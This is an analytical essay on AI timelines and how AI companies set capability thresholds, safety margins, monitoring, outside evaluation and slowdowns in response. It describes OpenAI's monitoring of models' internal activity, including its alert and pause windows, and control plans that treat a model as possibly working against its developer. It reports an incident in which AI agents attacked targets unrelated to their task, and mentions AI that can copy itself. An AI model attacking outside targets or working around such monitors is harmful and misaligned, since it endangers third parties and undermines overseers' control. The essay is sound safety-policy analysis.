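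Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. More people will probably work on AI risk as it gets closer, and each extra person will then make less difference. If the danger comes early, the people who would have joined later will never get the chance to help.

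For example, suppose the world will have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work by 2030 and 200,000 by 2050, and that each doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra researcher-year today is then worth 20 times as much if AI arrives in 2030 as if it arrives in 2050. Even if AI has only a 10% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 90% chance of arriving in 2050, the 2030 case accounts for about 69% of the expected value of that research.

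This is the best argument for giving early scenarios most of the effort, but it applies only to direct research. Suppose someone can instead spend the year recruiting people who will do ten years of research between 2030 and 2050. Recruiting helps only if AI arrives late, but it is still the better choice unless the chance of an early arrival is above 31%. If it produces a hundred years of research, as in Ord's more hopeful example, that threshold rises to 83%.

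Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that a later arrival gives people more time to understand the problem. It also argues that, if humanity avoided an AI takeover, a later arrival would help society deal with the other problems that very fast technological change brings, but would probably leave authoritarian countries in control of more of the future. The essay concludes that work against a takeover probably has the most effect if AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work most valuable toward the early end of that range.

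### Hedging without betting everything on an early date

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends *hedging* against an early arrival, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much. He worries that some of them are in effect betting on an early date.

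His main example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, publish and have a real effect. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A project that takes this long is still worth choosing if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative.

The earlier someone expects transformative AI to arrive, the greater the advantage the slow project needs. If they think it has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the slow project should be at least twice as good, and at 90% it would have to be ten times as good. Some projects might be that much better. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, since Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it in 2009. But few projects grow like that,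 and it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

Preparing for a late arrival also means relying less on how the world looks now. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies might lead AI development, and American export controls might have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry. A plan that depends on persuading the heads of today's leading companies could be excellent if AI arrives in 2028 but useless if it arrives in 2035. Training researchers or starting a new field is less affected by such changes, but it could take too long to help if AI arrives in 2028.

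## How AI companies can respond to uncertain timing

An AI company doesn't know when its models will become dangerous, but unlike a philanthropist or a government adviser, it has some control over when that happens. It can tie safeguards to what its models can do, start building those safeguards early, keep plans ready to use at short notice, let outsiders check its work, slow down, or carry on and fix problems as they appear. The leading companies do several of these at once, and events in 2026 tested some of them.

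### Safeguards tied to capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards. This approach seems to need no forecast of when AI will reach those levels, because a model that crosses a threshold in 2056 gets the same treatment as one that crosses it in 2028.

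OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three areas of ability, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, High hacking ability requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before public release and, probably, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI had not yet specified what Critical ability would require.

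On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. The Critical threshold alerted the company to the risk, but much of its response wasn't ready. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described security requirements that OpenAI had only started to put in place. A significant share of the company's work with Astra was still on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems.

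Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before models reach them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, describes that version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

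Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the threshold most relevant to timing, which concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

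Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together normally make training 9 times as effective each year, so doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective in a year. The new rate must be double the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI could greatly speed up progress without meeting this test. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI's help, but stays at the old rate with it. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the test isn't met because the pace hasn't risen above the old rate. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

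### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. An early revision, in October 2024, changed how the policy treats AI systems that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Originally, this ability would have required stronger safeguards, but Anthropic made it a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. The forecasters in FRI's adversarial collaboration chose much the same ability as the best crux for predicting catastrophe.

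Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plan for its own automated AI research differs greatly from what it recommends for the industry. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the developer's own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody has trained dangerous goals into them, even by accident. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and report on the results.

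Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model past the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it needs time to match them. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and some are careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

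OpenAI made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Before that, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk".

The companies are right that one firm's restraint may achieve little. But if a company chooses a warning sign and its response in advance, nobody has to argue about what to do when the sign appears. If the response depends on what competitors are doing, the company still has to have that argument, probably in a hurry and with poor information about its rivals. Laws that apply to every developer would reduce the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, though it still relies mainly on its voluntary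 framework.

If advanced AI arrives within two years, policies much like the current ones will probably govern how the companies respond, but they are unlikely to matter much in thirty years. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy date from 2026, and a company that can rewrite its commitments every few months can't bind its managers in the 2050s to them.

### A threshold met on expectation

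In November 2026, Anthropic declared in a revised prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its AI research threshold, though it didn't think any current model had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two |
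| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had already missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

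The last two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The August figure was already close to the threshold. Brinsa reports that in the private version of that risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even so, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been met by July 15.

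The word "expect" in Anthropic's policy gives the company some warning time, because it can act before results confirm that the threshold has been met. A benchmark result shows how fast research was going when people built the model, which may have been months earlier. If Anthropic waited for several such results before declaring the threshold met, its safeguards would always be late.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check what a company expects. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company could also put off the declaration by claiming to expect nothing unusual. But Anthropic made an awkward admission just before selling shares, which is some evidence of good faith.

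The declaration's consequences are still unclear. Anthropic says it is "evaluating the implications" and will report further. Its promises to delay development and get outside reviews depend on having, or being about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. That wording doesn't clearly cover a threshold met by a forecast about future models.

### How much margin a safeguard needs

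A company that starts building a safeguard when models become dangerous has started too late. Suppose the safeguard takes 12 months to build, and task horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's recent trend. They will double about 3.3 times in those 12 months, which is a tenfold increase. The trigger therefore has to be at a tenth of the dangerous level. In general,

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(T/D)

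where T is the time between the trigger and a working safeguard, and D is the doubling time. The table assumes that AI becomes dangerous at a task horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right one.

| Assumptions | Safety margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months to build, doubling every 3.6 months | 10-fold | 198 hours |
| The same, plus 4 months to assess the model first | 22-fold | 92 hours |
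| 12 months to build, doubling every 7 months (the older trend) | 3.3-fold | 610 hours |
| 12 months to build, doubling every 1.8 months | 102-fold | 20 hours |
| 12 months to build, doubling every 2 years | 1.4-fold | 1,414 hours |

The extra four months in the second row are realistic, because METR's review of the August risk report came out almost four months after July 15, the date the report covers. In the fourth row, progress doubles in speed again and the trigger falls to 20 hours, which the best public models have already passed by reaching 27. If AI became dangerous at one working month instead of one working year, models would already have passed the trigger in the first row too.

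Anthropic's first policy included a margin of this kind. The company was supposed to test models early enough to leave a sixfold *buffer* in scale between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. If training becomes 9 times as effective each year, as in Anthropic's later example, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, so that training becomes 81 times as effective each year, the buffer lasts about five months. A fixed buffer therefore gives a company less time when progress is faster, which is when it most needs that time.

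Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. In October 2024 the company replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how much its models would improve with further scaling and research. It also extended the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests.

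Anthropic was honest to drop a number that nobody could measure, but it still needs a safety margin. That margin has to be larger if the company tests less often, because it may take longer to discover that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's current policy says that earlier thresholds with milder safeguards might be sensible, but doesn't define any for automated research.

The main criticism of any precise margin is that calculating it means dividing an unknown dangerous level by a changing growth rate. A company can partly avoid this problem by starting the slowest work without waiting for a trigger. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met.

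Starting early matters most if advanced AI is two years away, because AI may already have passed the capability level that should trigger a year-long safety project. If progress is slower and takes thirty years, a large margin between that trigger and the dangerous level becomes wasteful. For example, if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every two years, a company with a tenfold margin would start almost seven years before the danger arrived, when one year would have been enough. It might also build the wrong safeguards, because it would be designing them for systems it hadn't seen.

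### Plans that are ready at any time

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the arrival date of powerful AI as highly uncertain but considers 2030 or earlier plausible. It therefore favors an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers could put into practice quickly if they had to, so it concentrates on methods that fit into the way companies already train and run models.

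Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train models well, partly by using AI to help people judge answers that are too difficult for them to check alone. Because that training may fail, the second is to treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

OpenAI's new monitoring system is an example of the second line of defense. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If a model appears to have violated a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring a model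 adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

A rich company can afford that, and OpenAI put it in place within weeks. But safeguards prepared in advance can still miss the run that goes wrong or respond too slowly. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs in which models used tools. An hour is also a long time for an AI system that works several times faster than a person.

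If advanced AI arrives in two years, this approach is the most useful, because the AI will probably be built much like today's models. It would be less useful in thirty years if AI worked on different principles. Even then, restricting access and keeping logs would make sense, as they do for almost any powerful computer system.

A more serious objection is that a plan can be ready but inadequate. Google DeepMind's approach mainly addresses AI that matches highly skilled people, but Hubinger worries most about far more capable systems. Nolan reports him as saying that Anthropic still has no plan for aligning those. An anytime plan would be ready for such a system, but nobody has shown that it would work.

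Irving describes the companies' shared strategy as using each generation of models to help supervise the next. The companies then need to plan only one step at a time. This is reasonable if the steps are small and people have time to check each one. But if AI research speeds up sharply, several steps could pass before anyone has finished checking the first, and a mistake in an early generation could affect the supervision of all the later ones.

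### Outside assessors and what they can disclose

The public is more likely to get a timely warning if outsiders can see what a company sees. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the most detailed test of this so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR received internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

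Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could report that something had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered. The missing material included forecasts of how future models would perform, which a reader would need to judge Anthropic's declaration in November.

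Through the arrangement, the public still learned that METR thought Anthropic might already have met the threshold. Without it, readers of the August risk report would have known only that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything, have 30 days to comment publicly, and judge whether the redactions were justified. They can't publish confidential information, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they say about its conduct.

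In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would examine how companies train their models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for other companies.

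In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

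The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report problems. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment when the evidence is missing, which is Brinsa's main complaint. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it, that the details could help other developers, is good if the evidence is about speeding up AI research, but a company could also use that reason to hide almost anything. METR's right to say whether a redaction matters is a partial check on this.

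Giving assessors permanent access would help most if advanced AI is only two years away, because a four-month delay in a warning would use up a sixth of the remaining time. If it is thirty years away, the bigger concern is whether assessors stay independent of the companies they depend on for access. But a longer wait would also give governments time to turn these voluntary arrangements into supervision with the power to act on what assessors find.

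### Slowing down, alone or together

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller runs.

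Nolan reports that on August 28, OpenAI began training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra. This may not have been the run that was on hold, since companies train models in several stages. But it shows that the slowdown was limited. OpenAI had delayed particular kinds of work until they met a higher standard, but it kept developing more capable systems.

Amodei then argued more broadly, in an essay published on September 12, that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company develops the chatbot Grok, all endorsed the essay within nine hours.

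Amodei uses *pacing* to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He doesn't want to halt training. His first step is embedded evaluators. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments.

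Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, also alarmed him. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He estimates that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

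Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like learning about human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

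Slowing AI development now makes more sense if advanced AI is near, because researchers could use the time to study models similar to it. If advanced AI is thirty years away and works very differently, today's models may be too unlike it for a year's delay to teach researchers much. The delay would postpone AI's benefits by the same amount in either case. This is one reason to tie a slowdown to observed capabilities and incidents, as OpenAI did, instead of to a forecast.

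### The lead over competitors

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, objected that slowing down would let adversaries with no such concerns catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down any more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

If American companies slow down alone, the most time they can gain without falling behind is the size of their lead over Chinese companies. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead lasts a year, during which the Americans make progress that would otherwise have taken six months, so they gain six months. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer but wouldn't increase the time gained. To get the one or two extra years that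 Amodei wants, American companies would need a lead of that length or an agreement that also slows China.

The calculation assumes that rivals' progress doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, they would also slow down somewhat when the Americans did, which would give the Americans more time. Better security against theft would also give the Americans more time, so it's one of the few measures that both Amodei and Sacks have reason to want.

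Competition between American companies makes it harder for any of them to slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they don't trust anyone else to be as responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it won't limit its pace on its own, beyond admitting the evaluators. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

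An agreement between companies would solve part of this problem, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Governments normally forbid competitors from agreeing to limit production. In their public statements, the executives also did not specify how much of a slowdown would be enough.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was either a bid to get rules written in their favor or an election-season ploy. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) answers that the leaders may well be acting out of self-interest and the danger may still be real. Altman did make a visible sacrifice when he said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though the listing was reportedly already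 behind schedule.

Sacks's challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity but a poor test of the policy. A company that refuses to slow down alone may sincerely want all companies to slow down together, just as someone can support a higher tax without voluntarily paying more. It would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the companies lobbied for binding limits and accepted them when a government offered them.

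### Carrying on and learning from use

The case for continuing to develop AI is that companies learn how to make it safe mainly by building and using it, and that people lose a great deal by waiting. Amodei makes both points. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic see no inherent conflict between capability and safety. They say that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be more severe when they don't. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A company that stopped improving its models might then have to defend itself with weaker models than its attackers use.

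The Hugging Face incident is the best example of learning this way. It exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and in the barriers around its research computers, and the company began repairing both within weeks. Amodei reports that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and wants every leading developer to act as if this one had happened to it. A laboratory exercise might not have persuaded so many people to act.

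But this kind of learning works only while the failures are survivable. Amodei points out that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. Repairs also take time. If a repair takes six months and task horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, by the time it's finished it will have to protect against models with horizons about three times as long.

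Companies can make and correct mistakes with weak systems before building strong ones, but this response depends more than any other on how much time is left. If advanced AI is thirty years away, they can do this over many generations of models, and stopping now would sacrifice decades of medical and economic benefits. If it is two years away, they may get only a handful of generations, and would have to find a way to align superintelligence within them.

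Hubinger's admission is hardest to answer in that second case. A company that continues without a plan is betting that it will find one in time. Someone who thinks developers will learn what they need to know from how models are used can reasonably take that bet for the next model, because its abilities will probably be close to those of the last. The bet is much harder to justify for a superintelligence, because people may not get another chance after the first serious failure.
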